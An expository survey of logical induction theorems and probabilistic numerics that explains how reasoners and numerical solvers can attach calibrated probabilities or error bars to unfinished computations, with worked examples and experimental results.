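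The proof is another betting argument. Suppose that from some day onwards the bias stayed below −2ε, for some small positive ε. A trader with a budget of $1 could buy a little of every sentence that the rule picks until the budget ran out, and would eventually make a profit of at least ε. Other traders could start the same strategy on later days, so together they would exploit the market. If the bias stayed above zero, traders could profit by selling. The bias therefore cannot stay on one side of zero, and since each new forecast changes the average by less and less, it must pass close to zero when it changes sign.

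If every claim in the block example has a weight of 1, the bias is 0.5 minus the fraction of claims so far that are true. The bias swings between about −0.4 and +0.4, which is consistent with the theorem.

### The feedback condition

A further theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, guarantees that the bias settles at 0 if the counted forecasts are far enough apart for a program to compute each answer before the next one is due. Suppose the weighting counts only the forecasts made on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, with f increasing. If a program can compute whether the sentence for day f(k) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(k + 1), then Bₙ → 0.

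Timing matters for a trader that starts with $1 and bets that prices are too low. On day f(k) it spends a small fraction of its wealth on shares in the day's sentence. By day f(k + 1) the answer is easy to compute, so the inductor's price for that sentence is already near $0 or $1. The trader sells, then bets the same fraction of its new total. If the inductor charges 50 cents for claims of which 60% are true, and the trader always buys a tenth as many shares as it has dollars, each bet raises or lowers its wealth by 5%. After 1,000 bets with 600 wins, it has more than $6,000. It never goes bankrupt, because the result of each bet is available before it sizes the next.

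When answers arrive late, the trader must place many bets before it learns how any of them turned out. In a block of 10,000 equivalent claims, all its purchases amount to one big bet on one digit. It must keep that bet small to avoid ruin, so it gains no more from the block than it would from a single claim. No trader can then profit enough to force the inductor's average over the whole record to become unbiased. The inductor does become unbiased on a test that meets the feedback condition, but such a test can count at most one claim from each of the later blocks, so it ignores nearly all of the inductor's forecasts.

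Earlier in 2016, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor examined how the same delays distort the scoring of forecasters in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They had in mind a learner that watches many small computations and has to predict ones too large to run, such as where a ball ends up in a big physics simulation. To make the right probabilities well defined, they replaced the digits of π with fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they see each coin's result only after their last prediction of it.

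The best forecast is always 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who is always certain of heads scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong. If the fifth coin lands heads, the gambler has been wrong at most 1,111 times in 11,111, so the gambler's average score is at most 0.10 and appears to show the better forecaster. If the fifth coin lands tails, the average is at least 0.90. The ranking keeps reversing however long the test goes on.

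Researchers in online learning, the study of prediction from a stream of data, often require a forecaster's average regret to shrink to zero. Regret is the difference between the forecaster's total error and that of the best forecaster in a comparison group. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that no forecaster can meet this standard here if the group includes one gambler who always says heads and one who always says tails. A forecaster that leans towards tails, or stays at 0.5, falls behind the heads gambler by at least 0.15 per forecast whenever the newest coin lands heads. The reverse happens with tails. A forecaster could keep up with both gamblers only by leaning the right way on every coin, which nobody can do with fair coins. Giving later forecasts less weight would fix this example but would fail if the blocks grew faster.

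Their own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a chain of forecasts in which each was made after the answer to the previous one had arrived. It then copies the forecaster that does best in its least favourable comparison. EvOp converges to the best possible forecasts on any subsequence where at least one available forecaster is already optimal. If none is optimal, EvOp is not guaranteed to match the best of them. Progress can also be extremely slow. If the first usable comparison comes at step 1 and each later one comes at ten times the step of the one before, the twenty-first comes at step 10²⁰. The theorem is about random outcomes, and extending it to fixed computations would require a definition of randomness relative to forecasters with limited computing power, which the three researchers did not have. It still helps in interpreting a calibration record, where ten thousand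 forecasts that all depend on one unknown fact provide about as much evidence as one forecast.

### One bad day, or a billion

An inductor remains a logical inductor even if all its probabilities on day 23 are set to 0, as in the earlier example. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations. It means that a logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule, the statistician's maxim that one should never assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. A logical inductor can be certain of something false or unproven one day and correct itself later, whereas a Bayesian cannot, because Bayes' theorem never moves a probability away from 0 or 1.

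The correction can take a very long time to show up in the record. Suppose an inductor sets its prices 50 cents too low on each of the first billion days and has no bias after that. After n days, its average bias is −0.5 × 10⁹/n, which stays larger than one percentage point until day 50 billion. This inductor still satisfies every calibration theorem described above. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies this as a gap in the theory, which gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. An engineer therefore cannot use the theorems to determine how many forecasts to wait for before trusting a system's stated probabilities.

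### Knowing one's current probabilities

The formal language can describe any computer program, including the one that calculates the inductor's own probabilities. "On day n, my probability for φₙ is more than 70%" is therefore an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, and the inductor assigns it a probability too. Without some guarantee against it, an inductor could give φₙ a probability of 90% and also give a high probability to the claim that its probability for φₙ is below 50%.

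The introspection theorem rules this out in the long run. Let ψₙ be the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ", where a fast program can work out the two limits from the prices. For any sequence of margins δₙ that a fast program can list and that shrinks to zero, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

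For example, an inductor that prices φₙ at 75 cents on a late enough day will assign a probability near 1 to the statement that φₙ's price that day is above 70 cents. Trades can depend on the day's prices, so traders could profit if the inductor persistently mispriced statements about those prices.

Like the calibration theorem, the self-knowledge theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. If every probability is 0 on day 23, for example, the sentence "my probability for φ today is below 10%" is true, but the inductor gives that sentence probability 0 as well. The theorem also depends on the inductor having its own program available as a mathematical object. A language model does not have this, so experiments are needed to determine whether it can report its own confidence accurately.

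### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The introspection theorem gives no guarantee when a probability is at the edge of the range, and some sentences drive their own probabilities there. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on day n. In a human version from Garrabrant and colleagues, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. Becoming confident that the claim is true raises your probability above 80% and makes the claim false, while deciding that it is false lowers your probability and makes it true. A logically omniscient reasoner would have to give the claim a probability of either 0 or 1, and both would be wrong.

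The inductor's price for χₙ tends to 80 cents. As with the earlier sentence about a price below 50 cents, the market can settle because the traders' orders vary continuously with the price. It settles so close to the threshold that the traders can't tell which side the price will end up on. To any efficient test, the price looks about 80% likely to land just below the threshold and 20% likely to land on or above it. If it looked more likely than that to land below, a share would be worth more than 80 cents and traders would buy. By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, the running proportion of these sentences that are true also keeps returning to 80%.

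The usual proof that honest reporting gives the best expected Brier score assumes that the chance of the event doesn't depend on the report, but here it does. A forecaster who wanted only a good score could state 79.99% every time, which would make every χₙ true and give an average score of about 0.04 (lower is better). The inductor, with prices near 80% and about 80% of the sentences true, scores about 0.16. Yet the forecaster is badly calibrated, since the sentences it puts at just under 80% are true 100% of the time. An AI system's forecast could also affect the outcome, for example if it forecast that it would probably fail at a task and its overseer stopped the task as a result.

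### Trusting one's later beliefs

An inductor can also hold beliefs about the prices it will set in future. The relevant theorems use its expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the output of a slow program. On day n this is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Let f(n) be a later day. It may be extremely far off, provided that a program can work out which day it is in time polynomial in f(n) itself. For any sequence of such quantities that a fast program can list,

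Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)") → 0.

So today's expectation of the program's output comes to match today's expectation of what the inductor will expect on day f(n). Applied to the truth of a sentence, this becomes the theorem of no expected net update:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)") → 0.

This is a long-run form of the same martingale property. Once an inductor has learned how its expectations work, it adopts now any later probability it can predict, so it will not give a claim 30% today while expecting to give it 60% next month.

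An inductor can estimate its present probability accurately without being able to predict its future answer. Suppose it gives 10% today to the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7, and the deductive process will have settled the claim by day f(n). By the introspection theorem, the inductor is nearly certain that its current probability is close to 10%. It can also be nearly certain that its probability on day f(n) will be close to 0 or 1, but it gives only about a 10% chance to ending near 1 and about 90% to ending near 0. If it were confident of ending near 1, its present probability would already be close to 1. Introspection therefore doesn't help with any of the forecasts about an unfinished run described at the start, such as whether the answer will be right or how much work remains.

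A related theorem covers trust in particular future opinions. Roughly, it states that

Pnow(φ | Plater(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the symbol ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes in the long run". Suppose an inductor currently finds φ unlikely. If one asks how likely φ would be on the assumption that the inductor will later give it more than 95%, the answer should be at least about 95%. The inductor treats its own later confidence as a sign of truth.

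Garrabrant and colleagues state this theorem with a gradual threshold because a sharp one would make it false. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), I will give this sentence less than 50%". Given that the inductor's probability for φ on day f(n) is exactly 50%, φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self. Given only that this probability is extremely close to 50%, the inductor gives φ a probability of roughly 50%. It can therefore generally trust its later beliefs while recognising a case where they are bound to be wrong.

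These properties relate the inductor's beliefs to one another and don't require them to be accurate on a given day. An inductor's current belief could match its expected later belief perfectly while both were far from the truth. Pressure from traders improves the beliefs, but only in the long run.

### Choices that depend on the forecast

Seidenfeld and his co-authors complained that accounts of logical uncertainty lacked a theory of decision. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, offer one for an agent that faces an endless series of choices. In each round the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The estimate is a forecast of the result of the agent's own choice, and the theory puts two conditions on it.

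The agent must not overestimate its rewards, meaning that the average of its estimates minus its rewards must have a long-run upper limit of at most 0. It must also test some rival hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and gives a figure for the reward, called its promise. If a hypothesis's promise exceeds the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

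Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known payment x and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment is always x, so the agent can give a lower estimate in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 0.5, and since it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

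The theory also handles choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent itself. In one problem, option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An omniscient agent that foresaw itself choosing A would value B at 1 and switch to B, but if it foresaw itself choosing B, it would switch back. No agent can therefore both know its choice in this problem in advance and choose the option it values most. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by assigning rewards only to options the agent takes. The hypothesis "choose A, expect 0.5" is correct whenever the agent follows it, and B pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent learns to choose A in nearly every round. The agent does badly when measured by regret, because B would have paid 1 in every round in which it chose A, but it could never have received that reward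 by choosing B.

These agents also need much less computation than the logical inductor described earlier. The construction holds an auction in each round, where each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. If each hypothesis needs at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent that meets the criterion for all hypotheses of a given speed can itself run at that speed.

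The guarantee about self-forecasts is one-sided, however, because an agent's estimates may stay too low forever. The agent also doesn't assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and it is not known whether a modified criterion would produce coherent ones. The agent still learns only in the long run, so its early bets on digits of π need not be sensible. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory of limited reasoning could do everything people might want from it, such as giving the odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

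## Probabilistic numerics and tests of its error bars

Probabilistic numerics covers a much narrower set of unfinished computations than logical induction, mainly integrals, systems of linear equations, optimisation problems and differential equations. However, its algorithms are practical to run, and researchers can compare the algorithms' uncertainty estimates with the actual errors.

Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, treat numerical error as uncertainty that comes from missing information. The exact value of an integral, for example, depends on infinitely many values of a function, and a computer can evaluate only some of them. A probabilistic numerical method starts from a prior distribution over the unknown quantity, treats each evaluation as an observation, and uses Bayes' theorem to compute a posterior distribution. The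 mean of the posterior is the estimate and its standard deviation is the error bar.

Following the statistician Persi Diaconis, Hennig and his co-authors report that Henri Poincaré seems to have proposed this approach in the nineteenth century. *Probabilistic Integration* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2017) credits F. M. Larkin (1972), Joseph Kadane (1985), Diaconis (1988) and Anthony O'Hagan (1992) with the first clear statements of the approach's philosophical foundations.

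Numerical analysts already had ways to study errors. The trapezoid rule, for example, joins neighbouring values of a function by straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. A standard theorem states that its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N when the number of evaluations N grows, but the theorem leaves a constant unknown, so a user can't calculate the current error from it. Many programs also estimate their error while they run, mainly to determine when to stop. These estimates are informal, and the next program in a chain cannot combine them with its own.

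A posterior distribution can be passed along a chain of computations. Briol and colleagues tried this when choosing among 56 statistical models, each scored with one integral nested inside another. With the usual method, which ignores numerical error, the winning model changed with the random seed. With the probabilistic version, either of two models could be the best. By its estimate, most of the numerical uncertainty came from the outer integral, so more computing time was best spent there.

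### Integrating a function with a random path as the prior

Suppose a program has to integrate a function f from 0 to 1, and f(0) = 0. One possible prior for f is the Wiener process, a model of the jittery path of a particle in a liquid. The path starts at 0, and over any stretch of length h it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance h, independently of its changes elsewhere. Before the program evaluates f, the integral has mean 0 and variance 1/3 under this prior.

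The program now evaluates f at the ends of N equal intervals of length h = 1/N. The posterior follows in four steps:

1. Between two neighbouring points with known values, the average path is the straight line that joins them. The posterior mean of the integral is therefore the area under these lines, which is the trapezoid rule.
2. Individual paths stray from the line. At distances s and t from the left end of the interval, with s ≤ t, the covariance of the two deviations is s(h − t)/h.
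3. The variance of the area between the path and the line is the double integral of this covariance over the interval, which equals h³/12.
4. Deviations in different intervals are independent, so their variances add up to N × h³/12 = 1/(12N²).

The survey *Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026) gives the same result for intervals of unequal length, where the variance is one twelfth of the sum of the cubed lengths. This family of methods is called Bayesian quadrature. The prior is usually a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The Wiener process is one example.

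Take f(x) = x², whose integral is 1/3. With N = 2, the program uses the values 0, 0.25 and 1, and its estimate is 0.375. The error is 0.042 and the standard deviation is 0.144. With N = 10, the error falls to 0.0017 and the standard deviation to 0.029. In general, the error is 1/(6N²) and the standard deviation is about 0.289/N, so ten times as many evaluations divide the error by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10.

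A small error proves little by itself, because even if the posterior is right, an error as small relative to the standard deviation as the one at N = 2 should occur about 23% of the time. The corresponding probability is 5% at N = 10 and 0.5% at N = 100, so the error bars become less plausible as N grows.

The error bars are too wide because x² is far smoother than a Wiener path. Halfway between two grid points at N = 10, a Wiener path typically strays from the straight line by about 0.16, whereas x² strays by 0.0025. The deviations of x² also have the same sign everywhere, so the estimates fall from 0.375 to 0.344 to 0.336 as the grid doubles from 2 to 4 to 8 intervals. Under the Wiener prior, the expected revision at each stage is zero, as the martingale property requires, but anyone who knows that the curve bends upwards can predict that the next estimate will be lower.

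The width of the error bar depends on where the program evaluates the function, not on the values it finds. At N = 10 the standard deviation would also be 0.029 for the function 100x², although the error is 0.167, nearly six times as large. A prior with a fixed scale can therefore give error bars that are much too wide for one function and much too narrow for another with the same shape.

Mahsereci and Karvonen explain that the standard deviation can also be read without probability, as the rule's largest possible error on a class of functions. For the Wiener prior, these are the functions that start at 0 and whose squared slope has an integral of at most 1. If the integral is larger but finite, the error limit is the standard deviation times the integral's square root. The squared slope of x² integrates to 4/3, so at N = 10 the error cannot exceed 1.155 × 0.0289, or 0.033. The actual error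 is one twentieth of this limit. The guarantee does not cover typical paths of the Wiener process itself, because with probability 1 they are too jagged for the integral to be finite.

### Fitting the width to the data

A program can scale the prior by a factor σ, so that the path's variance over a stretch of length h is σ²h instead of h. This multiplies the error bar by σ but doesn't change the estimate of the integral. Hennig and colleagues point out that a classical rule generally corresponds to a family of priors like this, which share one estimate and differ in their error bars. They call the choice among them "uncertainty calibration".

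The most common way to choose σ is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. For the Wiener prior, this makes σ² the average squared change in f between neighbouring points, divided by h. For x², σ² = (4N² − 1)/(3N³), or 0.133 at N = 10. The standard deviation drops from 0.029 to about 0.011, which is still six times the error.

More data will not close this gap between the error bar and the error. In *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2023), Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues prove that for a function with a continuous slope, N times the fitted σ² tends to the integral of the squared slope. For x² the integral is 4/3, so σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The error bar then shrinks like N^(−3/2), more slowly than the error, which shrinks like N^(−2).

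Another option is leave-one-out cross-validation. The program hides each value in turn, predicts it from the others, and chooses the σ that best matches the sizes of the prediction errors. A point on the curve x² lies only h² below the line between its two neighbours, so most of these errors are tiny and the fitted scale is smaller. The formulas for x² give the following results.

| Intervals | Error | Standard deviation with σ = 1 | With σ from maximum likelihood | With σ from cross-validation |
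|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.0056 |
| 100 | 0.000017 | 0.0029 | 0.00033 | 0.000058 |

With cross-validation the error bar shrinks as fast as the error does, but it remains about three and a half times as wide.

Naslidnyk and colleagues study error bars for individual values of f rather than for its integral, and rate functions on a smoothness scale where a Wiener path scores 1/2. Their results suggest that maximum likelihood can adapt to functions with scores up to 1, and cross-validation to functions with scores up to 3/2. In one example, on a rough function that scored 0.2, maximum likelihood raised σ² to 3.7 and cross-validation raised it to 4.8. On a smooth function that scored 1.5, which is still less smooth than x², maximum likelihood lowered σ² to 0.067 and cross-validation lowered it to 0.019, and the error bars from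 maximum likelihood were visibly too wide.

A program that refits the scale σ as it goes can also become less confident after new evaluations. Under a fixed prior, the posterior variance never rises when data arrive. With refitting, the error bar can widen if a new value shows that the function is rougher than the earlier values suggested.

### Priors that are too smooth

A smoother prior would give much better results on x². An extreme choice is a prior that allows only polynomials of degree 2 or less. With evaluations at 0, 1/2 and 1, the posterior mean is then Simpson's rule, which weights the three values by 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. It returns exactly 1/3 for x². Mahsereci and Karvonen prove that the posterior variance is always zero under a polynomial prior with as many coefficients as evaluations, because the evaluations determine the polynomial completely. But the variance is zero even when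 the function isn't a polynomial. For |x − 1/2|, whose integral is 1/4, the method returns 1/6 with an error bar of zero.

Hennig and colleagues show both kinds of mismatch with less extreme priors. They first integrate the smooth function exp(−sin²(3x) − x²). With a prior similar to the Wiener process, the estimated error shrinks too slowly, as it does for x². With a prior that assumes very smooth functions, the estimate converges much faster and the error bar shrinks with it. They then integrate a jagged function drawn at random from the first prior. On this function, the method using the first prior is well calibrated, while the one using the smooth prior is strongly overconfident.

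A program can try to learn the smoothness from the data, but this is hard with few evaluations. Briol and colleagues tested a method that estimates how quickly the function varies. They integrated exp(sin²(Cx) − x²) from −5 to 5, with C = 5 as an easy case and C = 20 as a hard one that oscillates faster. For each number of evaluations, they drew the points at random 500 times and counted how often the method's intervals contained the true integral. With enough points, the intervals were too wide for the easy function and about right for the hard one. With few points, they were too narrow, because the method assumes the function varies gently until there is enough data to show otherwise.

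They also tried a model of the Teal South oil field, where one run can take hours, so an analyst can do only a few. They calculated the average value of each of nine parameters. The 95% intervals from Bayesian quadrature were sensible for six of the nine but too narrow for the other three, which would have misled a user. Standard intervals, based on the scatter of the random samples, were too narrow for eight.

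The same researchers prove that the posterior concentrates on the true integral as evaluations accumulate, if the prior suits the function. The theorem does not establish that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. Mahsereci and Karvonen consider some mismatch between prior and function inevitable outside toy examples.

### Testing error bars by simulation

Whether error bars are right on average depends on which problems the average covers. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, settle this by drawing the problems from the method's own prior. Their test applies to any procedure that takes a prior and some data and returns a distribution:

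1. Draw a true answer θ from the prior.
2. Generate the data that the procedure would see if θ were the truth.
3. Run the procedure on these data.
4. Record what share of the returned distribution lies below θ.

The procedure is strongly calibrated if this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the same holds for every suitably regular quantity calculated from θ. A 95% interval then contains the true value in 95% of the simulated problems.

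The trapezoid rule with variance 1/(12N²) passes the test when the functions are Wiener paths. Over many runs, about a tenth of the true integrals will fall in the lowest tenth of the posterior, a tenth in the next, and so on. For x² at N = 10, the share of the posterior below the true integral is 0.48, and for other smooth functions it would also cluster near 0.5. Smooth functions do not count against the method on this test, because the Wiener process practically never produces one.

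Exact Bayesian inference is always strongly calibrated to its own prior and data model, but so is a procedure that ignores the data and returns the prior unchanged. For the integration problem, that procedure would report a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.577 every time. It is calibrated but useless, like the constant forecast of 0.65 in the earlier example of twenty questions, so a user also has to check how accurate the estimates are.

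In practice, researchers use a version called simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues introduced in 2018. They repeat the four steps many times for one or a few chosen quantities and plot a histogram of the shares. A flat histogram is consistent with calibration. A hump in the middle means the error bars are too wide, since the truth is usually close to the estimate. Peaks at both ends mean they are too narrow. A procedure could pass for the chosen quantities and fail for others, so a flat histogram is necessary for strong calibration but does not prove it.

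Tests on problems that do not come from the prior are more demanding. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) describes one for a method that reconstructs the sources in a physical system from measurements. The test first sets the overall scale of the error bars using 10 practice problems, so that the average squared error equals the average stated variance. It then measures how often the 95% intervals contain the truth at each point of a 31 × 31 grid, over 200 random problems with two sources each. The coverage is uneven because the prior spreads its uncertainty evenly over the grid, while the actual errors are concentrated at the sources. Adjusting a single scale can correct the average width of the error bars and still leave them wrong at individual points.

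### Why a fast equation solver is too cautious

Many calculations in statistics and engineering require solving a system of linear equations Gv = b, where the matrix G and the vector b are known and v is not. Solving d equations directly takes a number of steps proportional to d³, so ten times as many equations take a thousand times as many steps. An iterative solver gives a rough answer early and improves it step by step. A probabilistic linear solver also gives a distribution over the true solution v* to describe the uncertainty from stopping early.

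In the Bayesian version, the solver starts from a normal prior for v*. At each step it picks a search direction s and calculates sᵀb. Since b = Gv*, this equals sᵀGv*, a weighted sum of the unknowns. If the weights are fixed in advance, the standard formula for updating a normal distribution applies exactly. Fixed or random directions therefore produce calibrated error bars, but the estimates usually converge slowly.

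The conjugate gradient method converges much faster because it derives its search directions from the problem, starting with b and continuing with combinations of Gb, G²b and so on. Its probabilistic counterpart, BayesCG, puts these directions into the same update formula. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2025) explains that this is a mistake because b equals Gv*, so the search directions depend on the unknown solution. The first number the solver calculates is bᵀb, which equals v*ᵀG²v* for a symmetric matrix G. This is quadratic in the unknowns, but the formula assumes it is linear.

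A system with two unknowns shows the effect. Suppose the equations are v₁ = 0.6 and v₂ = −0.8, and the prior for each unknown is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A solver that uses the fixed direction (1, 0) finds the first unknown. It estimates (0.6, 0) and gives a standard deviation of 1 for the second unknown, which is reasonable because its error there is 0.8. The conjugate gradient method starts in the direction (0.6, −0.8) and reaches the exact solution in one step. The formula still gives a standard deviation of 1 at right angles to that direction, as it would for a direction chosen in advance.

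BayesCG also tends to overestimate its error in large systems. It commonly uses a normal prior with covariance G⁻¹, under which the expected value of eᵀGe, where e is the error, starts at d, the number of equations. The update formula lowers this value by exactly 1 per step, whichever directions the solver takes. After 5 steps on 400 equations, the expected value is still 395. The actual value is usually much smaller because the conjugate gradient method chooses its directions to reduce eᵀGe as fast as it can.

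Researchers can avoid the problem by starting from a different type of solver. A stationary iterative method repeats one rule, v → Mv + g, with a matrix M and vector g for which the true solution v* satisfies v* = Mv* + g. Each step therefore multiplies the error, v − v*, by M. If v* has a normal prior centred on the starting guess, with covariance C, the error after m steps is normal with mean 0 and covariance MᵐC(Mᵐ)ᵀ. A probabilistic iterative method uses this covariance as its uncertainty.

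For example, the rule v → v/2 + b/4 solves the single equation 2v = b, and each step halves the error. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the solver reports a standard deviation of 1/2 after one step, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three, matching the rate at which the error shrinks. Its error bars are strongly calibrated even though it has not applied Bayes' theorem.

### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

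Hegde and co-authors wanted calibrated solvers for Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function from noisy measurements and attaches error bars to its predictions. With d measurements, the method has to solve a system of d equations whose matrix G contains the prior covariances between the measurements, plus a noise term. For large data sets, practitioners usually solve the system approximately and report the predictions as if the solution were exact.

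In 2022 Jonathan Wenger and colleagues proposed widening the error bars to allow for the unfinished calculation. Let K be the matrix of prior covariances between the predictions and the measurements, and let the solver report a covariance of G⁻¹ − D for the solution. The total covariance of the predictions then has two parts:

total = (k − KG⁻¹Kᵀ) + K(G⁻¹ − D)Kᵀ = k − KDKᵀ,

where k is the prior covariance of the predictions. The first part is the ordinary uncertainty from having limited, noisy data, which would remain after an exact solution. The second part is uncertainty about a computation whose inputs are all known. The two terms with G⁻¹ cancel, so the program never has to compute this expensive inverse.

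Hegde and colleagues prove that the total is strongly calibrated if the solver is. The theorem assumes that the function is a draw from the Gaussian process prior, that the noise model is correct, and that D does not depend on the measured values. A further condition makes the error from limited data uncorrelated with the error from stopping early, so their covariances add. This condition holds whenever the solver's estimate is a fixed matrix times the measurements plus a fixed vector. Estimates from solvers with fixed or random directions have this form, as do those from the Gauss–Seidel method, a classical iterative solver that updates the unknowns one at a time in repeated passes. BayesCG's estimate does not, because its matrix changes with the data.

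To test the theorem, they generated 1,000 functions on a square from the prior, each with 400 noisy measurements at random points, and stopped each solver after 5 steps. They used simulation-based calibration and checked whether the histogram was flat. The p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated method would produce a histogram at least as uneven, was 0.669 for Gauss–Seidel and 0.680 for random directions. For BayesCG it was 0.008, and the histogram had a hump, which indicates that the error bars are too wide. With more steps, the error bars of BayesCG narrowed until they matched its errors, so it is miscalibrated mainly when it stops early, which is when a user most needs to know the uncertainty.

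Calibration came with slower convergence when the directions were random, as one might expect. But Gauss–Seidel was more accurate than BayesCG in the first few steps, which surprised the researchers, and BayesCG overtook it only later. The pattern was the same on three public data sets, which covered concrete strength, bicycle rentals and road heights. Gauss–Seidel needs more computation as the number of predictions grows, so Hegde and colleagues recommend it only when there are few.

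They also applied both methods to a global map of air temperatures at midnight on 1 January 2024, using 64,700 points to fit the model and holding back 100 for testing. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because real temperatures aren't drawn from a Gaussian process prior. The p-value for Gauss–Seidel was 0.47, so the test showed no sign of miscalibration, while BayesCG clearly failed. The result for Gauss–Seidel is encouraging but weaker evidence than the simulations, because the test treats the errors at the 100 points as independent, and they may be correlated since the points all come from one map.

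### Calibrated solvers that converge faster

Previously, the solvers with calibrated error bars tended to converge slowly, and the fast ones had poor error bars. In *Affine Tracing*, Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne (2026) try to remove this trade-off by extending the theory to more sophisticated solvers. Earlier proofs of calibration covered only iterative methods that repeat the same rule at every step and whose matrix meets a condition that is difficult to verify. The new theorem allows the rule to change between steps. It requires only that each step be affine (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) and that a solver that reaches the true solution stay there.

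The argument is the same as for a repeated rule. If the steps multiply the error by M₁, M₂, …, Mₘ, the final error is the starting error times their product, and the solver reports the covariance that this product implies. The researchers also prove that Bayesian solvers whose directions do not depend on the solution are a special case of these iterative methods. The same argument therefore justifies the error bars of both types of solver, which earlier work treated as competing approaches.

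The remaining obstacle was that a good solver may combine many operations, and working out the product of their matrices by hand is slow and error-prone. Affine tracing automates this. It runs ordinary solver code on a symbolic placeholder instead of a starting guess and records each operation in a graph. It then deletes the shifts, which don't affect the covariance, and passes the prior covariance through the remaining matrix multiplications to get the error bars. A second tool rearranges the formulas so that the inverse of the matrix cancels, as computation-aware Gaussian processes require.

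Hegde and colleagues used the technique to build a probabilistic version of multigrid, a fast method that corrects its estimate on a coarse grid before refining it on a fine one. The automatically generated solver ran faster than the version they derived by hand because it avoided tracking covariances between intermediate results. On simulated functions with 10,000 measurements, multigrid reached a given accuracy in less time than Gauss–Seidel or BayesCG. On another temperature map, with 36,450 measurements, multigrid's error dropped quickly and then levelled off near BayesCG's final error.

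The theorem still excludes the conjugate gradient method and its relatives, the standard solvers for large systems in which most coefficients are zero. Their steps are not affine, because each one depends on the unknown solution. Earlier experiments suggested that running such a solver on many solutions drawn from the prior, and using the spread of the results, gives calibrated error bars. But this takes many runs to judge how far to trust one, and the computing time might be better spent finishing the original calculation.

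## How the two approaches compare, and heuristic estimators between them

Logical induction and probabilistic numerics come from different fields, but both assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues open their 2016 paper on inductive coherence with this shared problem. They cite the call by Hennig and colleagues for numerical methods that report the uncertainty in their own calculations, then ask how a reasoner could hold such beliefs about any computation that logic can describe. For example, a programmer might want to know which of two algorithms will be faster on a particular data set without running both.

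| | Logical induction | Probabilistic numerics |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Any sentence of a formal language | A number or function, such as an integral |
| Source of the prior | The order in which the algorithm lists traders | A distribution that the user chooses |
| Evidence | Theorems from a slow deductive process | Results of smaller calculations, such as values of the integrand |
| Revision of beliefs | New market prices each day | Bayes' theorem, or the covariance that a solver's steps imply |
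| Cost of a belief | An enormous amount of computation, whatever the sentence | Anything from almost nothing to more than the original calculation |
| Beliefs about its own beliefs | Any statement about its own probabilities | Only forecasts of its later estimates |
| Guarantee | In the long run, along sequences of claims | After any number of steps, on average over problems drawn from the prior |

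### Range, evidence and priors

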